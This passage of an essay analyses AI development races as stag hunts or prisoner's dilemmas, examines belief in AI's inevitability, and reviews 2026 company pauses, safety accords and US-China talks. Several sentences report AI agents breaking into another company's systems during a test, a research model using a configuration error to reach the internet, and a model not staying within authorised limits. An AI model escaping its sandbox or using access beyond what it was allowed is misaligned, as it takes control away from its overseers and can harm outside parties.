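In a stag hunt, trust is enough to prevent the race, and inspectors can help create that trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting your rival only makes racing look safer, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a fine of more than 1 on anyone who races.

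A stag hunt also gets harder with more players. Suppose a company has five rivals, and one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone who holds. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to hold before the company should hold too, because the chance that all five hold is then about ½ (0.87⁵).

### Believing that it will happen

Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable will probably also expect a rival to race to build it. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to start the race. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how several well-known writers came to expect transformative AI.

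Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 that we could be surer of the coming singularity than of the technical process that would cause it. Kurzweil went further. He described the growth of intelligence as a lawful process that began with the Big Bang and ends with intelligence filling the universe, and he called the singularity our "destiny". Bostrom considers superintelligence likely but not certain, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he bases his estimates of when it might arrive on surveys of experts instead of on Vinge's or Kurzweil's arguments.

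Fisher and Severini doubt that this frees Bostrom from relying on those arguments, because many of the experts may have already absorbed them. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences organized by the people who ran the surveys. This is a good objection to those surveys. But in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the combined forecast was still an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

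In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs AI at Microsoft, sometimes treats exponential growth as part of the nature of technology and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of company leaders. The difference matters because a government can change incentives. Suleyman seems to agree. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him as saying in late 2026 that there is "no path forward without regulation".

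Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) made the same complaint about an earlier generation of forecasters, and added that they earn lecture fees and book contracts. The warning is right if the competitors are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it expected the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would race even without forecasts such as Vinge's. In either case, belief can't produce a machine that engineers don't know how to build.

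Drago objects to the view on moral grounds, saying it lets people speed up a harmful technology without feeling responsible. He calls it *technocalvinism*, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to automate. But they also argue that automation would be good, so their defence doesn't rest only on inevitability.

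Inevitability is a weak excuse. If a company deserves credit for cures that arrive a year sooner because of its work, it also deserves blame for any harm that arrives a year sooner.

Drago also thinks it's suspicious that people recruit for a cause they consider inevitable. He compares them to Marx, who predicted a revolution and wrote a pamphlet to encourage it. This argument is less convincing, because one can consistently believe that something will happen and try to make it happen sooner. Marx wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

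### Which game is AI?

Whether societies can refuse to build superintelligence depends mostly on what each thinks it would gain by building it while the others hold back. If a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, building it first could easily be worth more than sharing it, which would create a prisoner's dilemma. If the builder might lose control of it, building it first is worth less.

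Suppose racing has a probability *c* of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. Someone who races alone in the prisoner's dilemma then gets 4(1 − *c*) on average. If *c* is above ¼, this is less than the 3 they would get if neither side raced, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Two governments that agree about what winning is worth could therefore disagree about which game they are in, if one puts the risk of disaster at 10% and the other at 40%.

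One player whose payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race. That player will race whatever the other does. The other then does better to race and get 1 than to hold and get 0, even if its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

The players' statements in 2026 support both restraint and racing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in November that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might be beyond human control, as Ya Libnan reports. Anyone who believes this should see little value in building it first. President Trump said in the same month that the United States and China could agree on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is his name for AI.) The second statement describes a prisoner's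 dilemma, while agreeing on safeguards makes more sense in a stag hunt.

Under Barnett and colleagues' rule, the timing of the advantage also matters. The 2026 survey of executives suggests that it has come slowly for most firms. It may come sooner for a government that wants to break into another country's computers.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gave a name to the idea of slowing down together. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must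 slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had not formally agreed to do this.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

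Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes tests and repairs before the restart. Reuters also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

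Anthropic's pause was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage of training its next model, from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that smaller research projects continued.

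All these pauses were short compared with the companies' leads. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is at most about a quarter of that lead over China. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company can pause for that long if it doesn't fall behind. Not every company paused. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

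OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report. This is some evidence that safety mattered to the company, though a company whose agents keep escaping also has commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem.

### Accords, laws and a dialogue

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). If the companies are in a stag hunt, audits could help as long as the results are shared, because each company could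 then see what the others are doing. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, an accord without penalties would not change what they do, because each would still gain by breaking it.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to make the rules compulsory, which in effect means penalties. One rule covers AI that helps to build its successor. Anthropic already keeps a newly trained frontier model out of most research on future models for 14 days, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes six months and has to wait another three before it can help with the next, the feedback loop would take nine months instead of six, which would slow it by about a third without stopping it.

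David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He may be right about who would benefit. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law that binds its rivals, and so would a company that wanted to keep out competitors, so we can't infer the motive from the request. Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

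Governments made slower progress. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, in which Washington calls the subject super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the Americans also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said after the presidents met in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

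Three days before that meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips over Chinese objections, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes. The two countries are therefore trying to avoid accidents while still competing. Neither has agreed to build less capable AI, and a channel for reporting incidents doesn't require them to.

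### Delay or refusal?

The steps that companies and governments took in 2026 were all delays. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible, so none of these steps refutes their argument.

Some of the companies' statements go further. Yicai reports that OpenAI issued a conditional refusal in November, declaring that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as companies proved their safeguards. A low enough limit would effectively ban superintelligence for as long as it stayed that low.

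But a refusal has to be maintained every year. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With a yearly risk of 1%, it is about 61%. Japan held back from improving its guns for two and a half centuries, though someone who insists that refusal only delays a technology could still count this as a delay.

For AI, the yearly risk would probably rise. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that costs $10 billion to train today would cost about $41 million in five years ($10 billion/3⁵), and many more organisations could afford it. The trend would slow if researchers stopped working on better algorithms, but such research is much harder to detect than a very large data centre. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore have to lower its threshold every year.
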